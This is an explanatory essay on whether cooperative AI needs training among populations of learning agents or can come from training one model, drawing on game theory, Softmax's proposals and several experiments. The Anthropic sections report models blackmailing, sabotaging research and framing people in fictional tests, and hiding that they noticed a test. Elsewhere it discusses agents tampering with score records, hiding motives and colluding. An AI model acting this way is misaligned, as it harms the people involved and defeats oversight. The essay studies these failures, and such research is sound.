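# Does cooperative behaviour in AI need training in populations, or can one model be trained alone?

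## The question and the terms it uses

Cooperation means accepting some loss or risk to oneself so that a group of agents does better than if each sought only its own gain. Cells in a body, worker bees and people all cooperate, and they all developed this behaviour in populations, over generations spent among others who were changing too. AI developers, by contrast, mostly train one model, largely by itself, and then run many copies of it. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way can cooperate dependably.

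Some think AI systems will cooperate reliably only if they learn among many other learning agents. In *Align to flourish*, the research lab Softmax calls this process "organic alignment", after the way cells came to form organisms. Others think developers can train a model alone to cooperate, and that it will still cooperate when it meets other agents. Still others think the rules and incentives around agents matter more than either kind of training.

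The dispute mattered little in practice while language models mostly answered one person at a time. Developers now set models up as language-model agents, which pursue a task by taking actions, and these agents have begun to encounter each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more work in shared codebases, markets and other social systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks dealings between agents could outnumber dealings among people before anyone understands what makes them go well. In *Project Deal* (2026), the company describes a small market it set up among its own staff, in which Claude models represented both buyers and sellers and haggled over real belongings without going back to the staff for approval. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported that Anthropic was consulting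 law firms to learn how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of agents to emerge unplanned and trade too fast for people to oversee directly.

Making each agent loyal to its owner does not solve the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict when those people's interests diverge. They add that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A very small game is enough to show how two perfectly loyal agents can produce a result that neither owner wanted.

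### The prisoner's dilemma

Police hold two suspects in separate cells and ask each to confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating, because it helps the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. A common version replaces prison terms with points, where more is better, and uses the following payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, partner 5 |
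| **You defect** | you 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

If your partner cooperates, you get 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If your partner defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting scores higher either way, so you don't need to guess what your partner will do. Your partner can reason the same way, so you both defect and get 1 point each, when you could each have had 3.

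Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The game is also the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act that way. The word "selfishly" can mislead, because the argument holds whatever goals the payoffs represent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes. If the points measured money raised for two different charities, two devoted fundraisers would still end up with 1 each.

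Repeating the game changes the reasoning only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, the last round is the same as a single game, so both defect in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. John Nash distinguished between games of fixed and indefinite length in comments to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who were studying the game at the Rand Corporation around 1950.

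In the repeated game, each round is followed by another with probability *w*. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two players who use it earn 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Steady cooperation earns at least as much if *w* is at least 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and steady cooperation earns at least as much as this if *w* is at least 2/3. When *w* is that high, games last three rounds or more on average and no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than cooperating with it, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium.

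Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Repetition makes cooperation possible among agents who care only about their own score, but it doesn't guarantee that they will learn to cooperate. Whether they do can depend on how they are trained.

### Training alone and training in populations

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, Agarwal (2026) describes how developers usually apply it to language models. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of human writing. Human raters or AI classifiers then score its answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Increasingly, developers then train it on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

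All of this counts as single-model training, which means training on data, ratings or tasks in which no other agent is learning or being selected. People wrote the training text, much of which concerns promises, favours and betrayals, and they supplied many of the ratings. But nobody in the text changes their behaviour in response to what the model does. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes the usual training material more bluntly as "static, single-player problem sets".

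"Population-level training" is a looser term. It covers at least three arrangements, and they can teach quite different lessons.

In the mildest form of population training, one learner plays many partners whose strategies never change. The learner is trained to find the best response to those strategies, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* explains. In long repeated games with partners who always cooperate, it learns to defect, because defection pays 5 per round instead of 3. If all its partners play tit-for-tat, it learns to cooperate. A pool containing both kinds rewards defecting in the first round, cooperating in the second, and watching for retaliation. Against tit-for-tat, this probe loses one point, since the learner gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3. Against a partner who never retaliates, the learner can then keep defecting and gain two extra points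 in every later round. Partner diversity, meaning how much the strategies of the training partners differ from one another, therefore teaches this learner to tell partners apart but not to treat them well.

When the partners learn too, the problem becomes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and each affects the others' rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation compares it to dealing with a puppy, where one has to think about what the animal will learn from the encounter as well as what it will do next. In its example, two friends choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and each prefers a different one. If they go together, the friend who prefers that concert gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get nothing. If the Stravinsky lover always picks Stravinsky, a partner who learns from reward never gets anything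 by choosing Bach, and stops choosing it. Choosing one's own behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns is called opponent shaping. An agent can use it to steer a partner towards cooperation or, like the Stravinsky lover, to get the larger reward for itself.

Self-play is a special case in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Its partners improve as it does, but they vary little, and the agent may learn conventions that only its own copies share.

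The remaining arrangement is selection, which can work even if no agent learns anything during its life. A person or process copies the agents that score well and removes those that score badly. Suppose that in a large population some agents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with partners meeting at random for ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 each, two defectors score 10 each, and in a mixed pair the defector scores 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. Tit-for-tat then has the higher average score once it makes up more than one agent in seventeen, but it never does if the games last only one round.

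Those calculations concern selection among individuals. Group selection keeps or copies whole groups according to how well each group does, and it can have the opposite effect. For example, suppose there are two groups of ten, and every member plays one round with every other member of its own group. The first group has eight cooperators and two defectors, and the second has two cooperators and eight defectors. Defectors outscore cooperators within both groups, by 41 to 21 in the first and by 17 to 3 in the second. Across all twenty agents, defectors average 21.8 points and cooperators 17.4, so copying individuals in proportion to their scores spreads defection. But the first group averages 25 points per member and the second 14.2, so copying the whole of the better group spreads cooperation, although it also copies that group's two defectors.

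A kind of selection happens whether or not developers plan it. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks its students to imagine choosing their own AI assistant, and supposes that most people and companies would pick one that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. Buyers who choose this way are selecting among individual models, however each was trained.

### What "need" could mean

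The claim that cooperation needs population-level training may mean that such training is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it makes cooperation more reliable. Different evidence is relevant to each of these claims.

If population-level training is necessary, no model trained alone will cooperate dependably, so one clear counterexample would refute the claim. A language model learns from text by people whose habits of cooperation formed in populations. Someone could therefore accept that a population was necessary at some stage and still deny that the model has to be trained in one. The more useful question is whether the model's own training requires a population.

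Population training is sufficient if putting agents in a population produces cooperation without further help. This general claim is false by the arithmetic above, because a mixed pool of fixed partners rewards an exploiter. Anyone who defends the claim has to specify the partners, the rewards and the kind of selection.

Testing the claim that training in populations makes cooperation more reliable requires two models that differ only in how they were trained, with similar amounts of computing power, and a count of how often each cooperates. A single case can't settle it. This claim matters most to a developer deciding where to spend computing power. Agarwal writes that agents expected to bargain, form coalitions and repair trust "probably need training environments where those things are real", and compares this to coding, which models learned by reading code and did far more robustly once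 training let them run programs and see the results. The comparison fits the claim of greater reliability better than the claim that population training is strictly necessary, because the models could already write some code before they got that feedback.

### Behaviour and disposition

There is no settled definition of a cooperative agent, and the Cooperative AI Foundation calls defining one an ongoing area of research. Much of the difficulty is that an agent's cooperation in one game is weak evidence of what it will do in another.

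Two agents might each cooperate through a hundred rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, but for different reasons. One has a cooperative disposition, a tendency to cooperate that persists with new partners, in new situations and without supervision. The other has worked out that defecting loses points because its partner retaliates. Their records are identical, so a tester can tell them apart only by changing the conditions.

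The first test is to give the agent new partners, because it may have learned only the habits of those it trained with. New games test whether the agent recognises the structure of a situation or only its label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who each own a cap of the colour the other prefers, and who must each decide whether to hand theirs over. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the story has no prisoners and no move named "cooperate", so an agent that has only memorised the textbook version may not recognise it. One-shot play with a stranger, with no record kept, removes the threat of retaliation, so a calculating agent should defect.

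The tester can also add pressure to defect, for instance by telling the agent to maximise its own profit or by raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. In repeated games, if that payoff passes 6, two players who take turns exploiting each other average more than 3 points each per round, so turn-taking becomes the better way to cooperate. A tester who counts defections will then mistake turn-taking for a failure to cooperate.

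A cooperative disposition does not have to be unconditional, so an agent can have one and still refuse to cooperate with a known defector. If it kept cooperating, it would earn 0 each time and the defector would earn 5, which helps defectors multiply under selection among individuals. Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Hammond and colleagues class collusion as a separate kind of failure, since two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating with each other while their customers pay more. A test of disposition therefore has to state in advance whose gains and losses it counts.

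## The case for training among other learners

The fullest case for training agents among other learners comes from Softmax, an alignment lab founded by Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In an interview excerpted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear said that general principles govern how any group of learning agents becomes aligned, whether ants in a colony, people on a team or cells in a body. In "organic" alignment, peers find roles in a larger whole and keep their separate identities. Shear calls the usual approach "hierarchical" because the model follows the developer's direction.

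Put together from Softmax's mission statement and Agarwal's essay, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Individuals are aligned with each other when they share fundamental goals.
2. They come to share goals when they depend on one another and each has to learn its role from the rest, as cells did in forming bodies and people do in forming societies.
3. Control from above fails when the rules, or the person giving the orders, are wrong. This becomes more likely as the subordinate grows smarter.
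4. AI systems are growing smarter, so developers need systems that share people's goals and don't merely obey.
5. A model that has only read about a skill has a fragile version of it. The skill becomes robust once training includes feedback from the real activity.
6. In the case of cooperation, the real activity involves other agents who learn and respond.
7. Developers who want dependable cooperation should therefore train agents among other learners.

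### Shared goals and control from above

Softmax calls hierarchical alignment a "deceptive trap" because it works best while the AI is weak and mistakes matter least. A comment giving the lab's view under the post *Alignment first, intelligence later* argues that any written specification of good behaviour is a simplified model of goodness. Such models break down in situations far from those their writers had in mind, and a superintelligent system would meet many of these. The commenter says that training the system to follow orders instead only moves the problem, because eventually someone will ask for something bad or phrase a request badly, or the system will misread what the person wants. The commenter concludes that the only stable arrangement is one where the model "has agency and chooses to care about us". Shear therefore argues, in a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually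 Cares*, for AI that can refuse harmful requests.

This is a serious argument against relying on fixed rules or obedience, but it doesn't yet favour training in populations, because a developer who accepted all of it could still try to train a single model to care about people. The commenter leaves the question of training method to the reader.

The comparison with cells and societies links the argument to populations, but evolution's record is weak evidence here. Natural selection can't train an organism to follow a written specification, so the fact that it never did tells us little about how well that would work. The case for population training therefore depends heavily on the claim that social skills need social feedback, which Agarwal defends with a puzzle about two buttons.

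### The button poll

The puzzle comes from a poll that spread on Twitter in 2026. Everyone chooses a red button or a blue one. If more than half choose blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who chose red live.

Pressing red guarantees your own survival, while pressing blue never improves your chances and sometimes kills you. Red therefore weakly dominates blue for a person concerned only with staying alive. Everyone also survives if everyone presses red, but some people, such as small children, will press blue whatever the argument says. The case for blue starts from this fact, since blue needs only a majority to save everyone.

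Agarwal notes that red can lose its advantage for someone who values other people's lives, since one vote might decide the outcome, but thinks red is still better on most assumptions. The margin is thinner than that suggests. In a group of 101 people, your blue vote saves 50 people if exactly 50 of the other 100 press blue, but if fewer than 50 do, you die and save nobody. If you consider every number of other blue votes from 0 to 100 equally likely, the chance of saving 50 people is 1 in 101 and the chance of dying without saving anyone is 50 in 101, so someone who counts every life equally should be indifferent. Any evidence that the others lean towards blue then makes blue the better choice.

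The right choice therefore depends on how the other people choose, which is Agarwal's main point. The most people die when blue narrowly loses, because nearly half have pressed blue. If earlier polls had shown that one colour reliably wins, people could safely vote for that colour.

Agarwal noticed that when people put the puzzle to language models, those that answered quickly, or in the manner of a helpful assistant, often leaned towards blue. Models that reasoned at length, or that had a lot of training on formal problems, more often settled on red and cited the dominance argument. Agarwal attributes the quick answers to "cached social policies", habits such as protecting the vulnerable that models pick up from human writing and raters then reinforce. Training on maths and code teaches a model to strip away the story, find the formal structure and optimise. Someone who knows just enough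 game theory to find the dominant move may never ask whether they should be looking for what is best for themselves with everyone else's choice held fixed.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Agarwal grants that small changes in wording change the answers, and that a model can do some calculation even when it answers at once. Comparing a model family at different levels of reasoning effort doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. The poll is also not a social dilemma, because if everyone selfishly presses red, nobody is worse off. Pressing red is weaker evidence of an uncooperative disposition than defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because a model that presses red declines to take a risk for the people who might press blue but doesn't exploit anyone.

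### Reinforcement learning from social evolution

As a remedy, Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution" (RLSE), which would train agents where bargaining and trust have real consequences. It would reward agents for reasoning well about other reasoners and finding forms of cooperation that last even when an agent could gain by defecting, rather than for pleasing a rater, giving the correct answer or winning by any means.

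The comparison with coding fails in one respect, because an agent's score depends on the agents around it, whereas a program passes or fails its tests whoever runs it. If those other agents never retaliate, social feedback would make exploitation robust instead of cooperation, so the outcome depends heavily on how developers choose the partners and score the agents.

Agarwal's criteria for a useful norm are that others can predict it, weaker agents can learn it, it survives small changes in the population, and it doesn't require everyone to be exceptionally virtuous. Developers could test some of these criteria directly, for instance by replacing a few members of a cooperating group with weaker agents and seeing whether the rest still cooperate.

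### Rivals as a source of new problems

An older argument for training in populations concerns intelligence more than cooperation. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical solitaire game in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who finds it has nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

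A lone learner needs someone to keep inventing harder tasks for it, which is slow and expensive. When several learners train together, each one's improvement changes the task for the others, and as they adapt, they change its task in turn. Leibo and colleagues call this sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. They see the same process in nature, where early photosynthesising organisms added oxygen to the air, allowing oxygen-breathing organisms to evolve.

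Challenges can come from inside a group as well as from rivals. Suppose each user of a fishery gains by taking more fish, until together they ruin it. They can agree to punish anyone who takes too much, but punishing takes effort, and each user would prefer that the others did it. If they hire guards, they then have to monitor the guards. Leibo and colleagues suggest that, in general, solving one social dilemma creates another. If so, a population could endlessly generate new cooperation problems to learn from, without anyone designing them.

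Leibo and colleagues point out that learners who adapt to each other may not make lasting progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, they can cycle through the same strategies forever. Programs that learn by self-play avoid this partly by training against a wide range of their own older versions as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues think people escaped such cycles through culture, which preserves old discoveries so that new ones can build on them.

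Agents that learn together create new problems for each other as they adapt, a process called an autocurriculum. Even if the agents never return to earlier problems, this process only guarantees that the problems get harder, and learning to deceive a more suspicious partner is one such problem. Autocurricula are therefore a reason to expect population training to make agents more capable, but no particular reason to expect it to make them kinder.

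### Rewards shared among kin

In a talk to the Foresight Institute, Bloomin proposed pushing such a population towards cooperation by having agents share rewards as relatives share genes. Kin selection favours helping a relative because the relative probably carries the same genes as the helper. Bloomin's agents would likewise gain when certain others gain, so their relationships could fall anywhere between pure rivalry and pure teamwork. He hopes this variety will keep the agents learning without settling into permanent conflict. Metta AI, an open-source project that studies kinship and mate selection among agents in simple grid worlds, also uses reward sharing.

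The mathematics is clearest in work from outside Softmax. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gives each agent a string of artificial genes, and *h* is the share of positions at which two agents' genes match. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus *h* times its partner's. If two agents match at three genes out of four, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 becomes the following game.

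| Your reward when *h* = 3/4 | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 + ¾ × 3 = 5.25 | 0 + ¾ × 5 = 3.75 |
| **You defect** | 5 + ¾ × 0 = 5 | 1 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75 |

Cooperating now scores higher whatever the partner does, so there is no longer a dilemma. More generally, if cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, the agent scores higher by cooperating whenever *hb* is greater than *c*. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, the biologist William Hamilton's condition for natural selection to favour helping relatives.

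Rosseau and colleagues tested the scheme on 64 learning agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise one another but couldn't see each other's genes. They learned to cooperate with partners whose similarity exceeded *c*/*b* and to defect against the rest. When each agent received only its own payoff, they all learned to defect.

The experiment confirms that simple learners will find cooperation when the reward formula gives it the higher reward. The researchers wrote concern for others into that reward, so the experiment doesn't show that such concern arises from social life. Their measure of relatedness also gives higher values than the biological one. Two random strings of two-valued genes match at half their positions on average, so average members of the population help each other whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. Biologists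 measure relatedness against the population average, so they would score the same pair at zero.

Rosseau and colleagues also imagine a case that bears on safety, in which agents of type A share 60% of their genes with types B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If resources run short, B and C may fight, and A might either mediate or help one wipe out the other. Anyone who trained agents this way would also have to decide how closely "related" the agents are to people.

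### What Softmax has published

Softmax has so far published more argument than evidence. Its *Essays and research* lists two essays by Bloomin and Shear from October 2026, but no experimental paper. "Origins of Trust" discusses two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and "The Field of AI Alignment" surveys the main approaches to alignment, their funders and their weakest points. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, whose author has received research funding from Softmax, reports that small agents in the lab's early simulations tend to discover stable roles, but gives no measurements.

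Softmax has also built tests. *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a game called Cogs vs Clips, in which agents gather resources, run machines and defend a colony on an asteroid. They can communicate only by moving and by showing symbols such as a heart. Softmax assigns agents to teams at random and looks for agents whose teams do better than others. This is a good test of whether an agent can work with new partners. But the whole team receives one score, so no agent can benefit by making its teammates worse off, and the game measures skill at coordinating more than willingness to give something up. Softmax plans later versions that require agents to develop shared goals and that include people.

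Softmax's current project is a set of leagues where people and their coding agents build players for multiplayer games, study the results and try to climb the rankings. The company says that the cooperation and negotiation agents learn there "carry into the real world". This is the claim that most needs testing, because a ranking rewards whatever raises a player's own standing.

### Two objections

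An agent trained on its group's total score may come to care about the group, or it may care only about its own reward, which depends on the group. Both kinds of agent would behave alike in training, but they would behave differently once there was an easier way to get a high score than helping others, such as tampering with the program that records it.

Defenders can reply that reward can shape an agent's behaviour without becoming the agent's goal. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people ended up wanting sweet food and caring about their friends, and few of them think about spreading their genes. Agents raised where helping pays off might come to like helping in the same way. I find this reply persuasive up to a point, but human concern is also patchy, and someone who nurses a sick dog may still pave over an anthill. A developer would therefore still have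 to find out whom the agents care about. The same doubt applies to single-model training, where a model rated for kindness may only want good ratings.

Another worry is that a cooperating group may not survive a strong attacker, whether an outsider or one of its own members. Shear answers that hierarchical alignment fails like a coup, in which whoever takes the top position controls everything, while organic alignment fails like cancer, in which one part of the body grows at the expense of the rest but the rest can fight back. He thinks an AI that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous. He accepts that each agent has to keep realigning itself and can go wrong at any step, so the group also needs something like an immune system.

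A group of agents needs a way to contain members that turn on it, much as the immune system contains cancer. If 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning on the group in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The group can survive that if the other 999 can contain the damage, but not if attacking is much easier than defending. The comparison with cancer also assumes that agents fail independently. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, the same flaw could turn them all at once, leaving none to defend the group.

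### Risks that Softmax concedes

Agarwal admits that the natural examples of cooperation have a poor record. Multicellular life brought cancer, and human societies have produced slavery, factory farming and the threat of nuclear war. A population of AI agents might learn to defect and hide its motives faster because its members compete, and it could develop group habits that are hard for people to change. Agarwal still thinks the work is worth doing, partly because a world of many agents may be coming anyway, and partly because even a single dominant AI would have to get along with people and their institutions.

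A critic commenting on *Alignment first, intelligence later* adds that human groups aligned in this way have produced rulers like Stalin and Mao, and that AI agents might come to see people as parasites on the whole they form together. Softmax's original plan makes the second possibility easier to imagine. Small groups of agents would learn to align with each other, then combine into larger agents that repeat the process, and would align with humans only at the end. By then, the agents would have spent their whole training depending on one another and not on people. The newer leagues include people from the start, but as players and coaches in a game, so people and agents depend on each other far less than cells in a body do.

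## The case for training one model to cooperate

A language model starts with much of what people have already discovered about cooperation, because it learns from their writing. Evolution left people with feelings such as guilt and gratitude, cultures added contracts and courts, and people have written about all of it for thousands of years. To predict how a story about a broken promise continues, a model has to learn how the friend who was let down is likely to react. Agents trained only among other agents would have to discover cooperation from scratch, and might extend it only to each other. On this view, a developer can use what human populations have already learned without repeating the process.

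### Choosing a character

A model trained to predict human writing learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including swindlers as well as considerate people, so this training alone doesn't make it cooperative. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model with examples, ratings and rewards, makes one of these characters the model's default. Making a considerate character the default should take much less training than creating one from nothing, because the model can already imitate it.

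An experiment at Anthropic gives this picture some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional chance to sabotage cancer research and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved much more often under other names than as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. If so, post-training had improved the behaviour of the Claude character but had changed other characters little.

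A harder problem for the argument is that people who keep promises usually live among others who would remember if they broke them. A model can learn from text how such people behave and then act where nobody will remember what it did. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language-model agents often fail to act morally in social dilemmas when doing so would lower their payoff, even when the scenario makes the moral stakes explicit. The case for single-model training therefore depends on whether post-training can turn what a model learns from human text into a disposition to cooperate.

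### Inspecting and correcting one model

Developers who train one model can test something that doesn't change, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same until someone trains it again. A population of 100 different agents contains 4,950 possible pairs, and if the agents are still learning, test results for any pair start to go out of date immediately. A single model will also meet unfamiliar partners, but its own weights will stay the same from one encounter to the next.

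Researchers can also look inside a single model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This is useful to know because an agent that recognises tests might cooperate only during them.

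Correcting a model's behaviour may be getting easier too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, one at a time, by searching the literature and testing training methods. It improved the benchmark scores in all ten without making the models less capable.

These advantages have limits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Any flaw that the tests miss also reaches every copy of a model at once, just as a correction does.

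### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training that would carry over to situations nobody had foreseen. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to consider things like honesty and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model learned to give such reasons unprompted, and the rate fell to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read) of such material, it fell to about 1%.

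A different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, did as well with only 3 million tokens. To make it, the researchers divided Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, into sections. For each section, Claude invented a person with a related and difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work, then drafted and revised that person's request for help. Claude then wrote an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, reread the exchange alongside the relevant section, and rewrote the answer. When the researchers left out this final review and rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the advice.

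Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmful behaviour.

Some of the training did not generalise. Practising on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that practice, almost never used blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character.

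The document and advice training is a clear case of single-model training because no other agent was learning during it. But the tests measured serious misconduct, not cooperation. An agent that would never blackmail anyone might still take 5 points from a trusting partner. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to make a disposition generalize than about whether cooperation does.

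### Rewarding moral choices

Reinforcement learning can target cooperation directly if developers include moral concern in the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), using the repeated prisoner's dilemma to train Gemma2-2b, a small language model.

One of their rewards, the utilitarian one, is the sum of the two players' payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the model's reward would be as follows.

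| Sum of both payoffs | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
| **Model defects** | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating now scores higher whatever the partner does. Rosseau and colleagues' kinship formula gives the same scores when two agents match at every gene, but here one model can learn from those scores without having any relatives.

The other reward comes from duty-based ethics and penalises the model for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. The penalty does not apply after a partner defects, so the model may then retaliate.

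In some runs the partner played a fixed tit-for-tat strategy, so those runs count as single-model training. In others the partner was also learning. Models trained on the moral rewards learned to act on them, and a model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this. Some of the learned strategies also carried over to four other games. But the model with the utilitarian reward kept cooperating whatever its opponent did, even where this hurt both players. A model that had learned to seek the best total would have stopped cooperating in those cases, so this one seems to have learned which move to pick instead.

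*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the experiment because the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model generalises. It also objects that the experiment covers only certain games and ignores the reasoning behind the model's choices, and it raises the same objection to a simpler method from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025). In that paper, Lu, Chen and Hansen calculated what a selfish player and a morally motivated one would each do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained copies of GPT-4o to reproduce those choices. Both methods teach a model what to choose in a game, but real dealings between agents also involve persuasion.

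### Training an agent to persuade

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cooperate and to persuade its teammates to do the same. Their Red-Black Game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then decide its move by majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Payoffs are tripled in round five, multiplied by five in round eight and multiplied by ten in round ten.

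Hsing and colleagues compared seven models and chose the most cooperative, Kimi-K2, as a teacher. They simulated 10,000 games against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and several kinds of exploiter. Each game had one of five cover stories, such as two countries deciding whether to share vaccines. The teacher wrote speeches that responded to earlier speakers, argued from the welfare of both teams, and always ended in a vote to cooperate. The researchers filtered the speeches for quality and trained Qwen3-14B, the least cooperative of the seven, to produce similar ones. No other agent learned during this process.

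They then put one trained agent on a team with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B and used three new cover stories. The team cooperated in 62.2% of rounds, compared with 24.8% without a trained agent. A team of five trained agents cooperated in 95.6%. As a control, the researchers trained other copies the same way on general reasoning problems, and a team of five of these cooperated in only 31% of rounds. But a single control agent raised its team's cooperation to 41%, so part of the trained agent's effect may come from adding any agent that differs from the rest. The effect also varied between stories, and in a separate set of runs about a trade war, one trained agent raised cooperation only from 32% to 36%.

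The researchers then let the trained agent announce its vote but not argue for it. Cooperation fell to 38%, which removed about two-thirds of the gain. They concluded that persuasion drives the effect. Changes in the teammates' votes were consistent with this. On teams with one trained agent, 61 votes switched to cooperation after the discussion and 28 switched to defection.

The muting test is hard to interpret, though. Three trained agents who all vote to cooperate are a majority of five and should win every vote even when muted, yet the reported cooperation rate was only 50% with either three or four muted agents. Trained agents may often vote to defect when they can't write out their reasons. Or the figure may average both teams, with the other team always defecting. In that case, a team with one muted agent cooperated in about 76% of rounds, and muting removed none of the gain.

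### What spreads and what lasts

The largest effect was in Sugarscape, a simulation that was not used in training. A hundred agents move around a grid gathering sugar and spice. They need both to survive, and most can get enough only by trading. Once two agents have agreed to a trade, either can cheat. Hsing and colleagues instructed every agent to exploit others, but trained agents still completed a trade in 91.5% of encounters, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. Old age, rather than starvation, caused 85% of deaths among trained agents and 13% among untrained ones.

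This is good evidence that the disposition carried over to a new setting and persisted even when agents were instructed to be selfish. It doesn't show whether one agent can influence others, because all the agents in one population had the training and none in the other did.

To measure influence, the researchers mixed trained agents with altruistic starting beliefs into populations of neutral ones. Without trained agents, neutral agents completed trades in 34.8% of their encounters with each other. The figure was 34.5% when a fifth of the population was trained and only 38.2% when half was. Late in the simulation, the rate in the half-trained population rose to 55.3%, compared with 17.9% without any trained agents. But a developer who needs to supply half the population can't rely on one trained agent to make the others cooperate.

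The researchers also replaced the trained agents with unmodified ones in Red-Black teams that had settled into cooperation. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had included one trained agent, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had included three. It lasted best in the stories about vaccines and AI safety. The vaccine story is weak evidence of a lasting change, because Qwen3-14B had already scored 138 out of a possible 150 on it in the earlier comparison of models. The agents could also still see how earlier rounds had gone, so they may have continued a pattern that was working. Hsing and colleagues say that a fresh game would distinguish between these explanations, and leave it to future work.

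The method is equally effective at reducing cooperation. One agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among unmodified LLaMA agents from 62% to 13%. A group that cooperates because of its most persuasive member may stop cooperating if a more persuasive defector joins.

### Whether others can exploit such an agent

Hsing and colleagues deliberately kept retaliation out of the training data. They told the teacher to maintain its principles even if exploited, and their quality score rewarded cooperation after the other team had defected. Other teams could easily exploit an agent that learned this perfectly.

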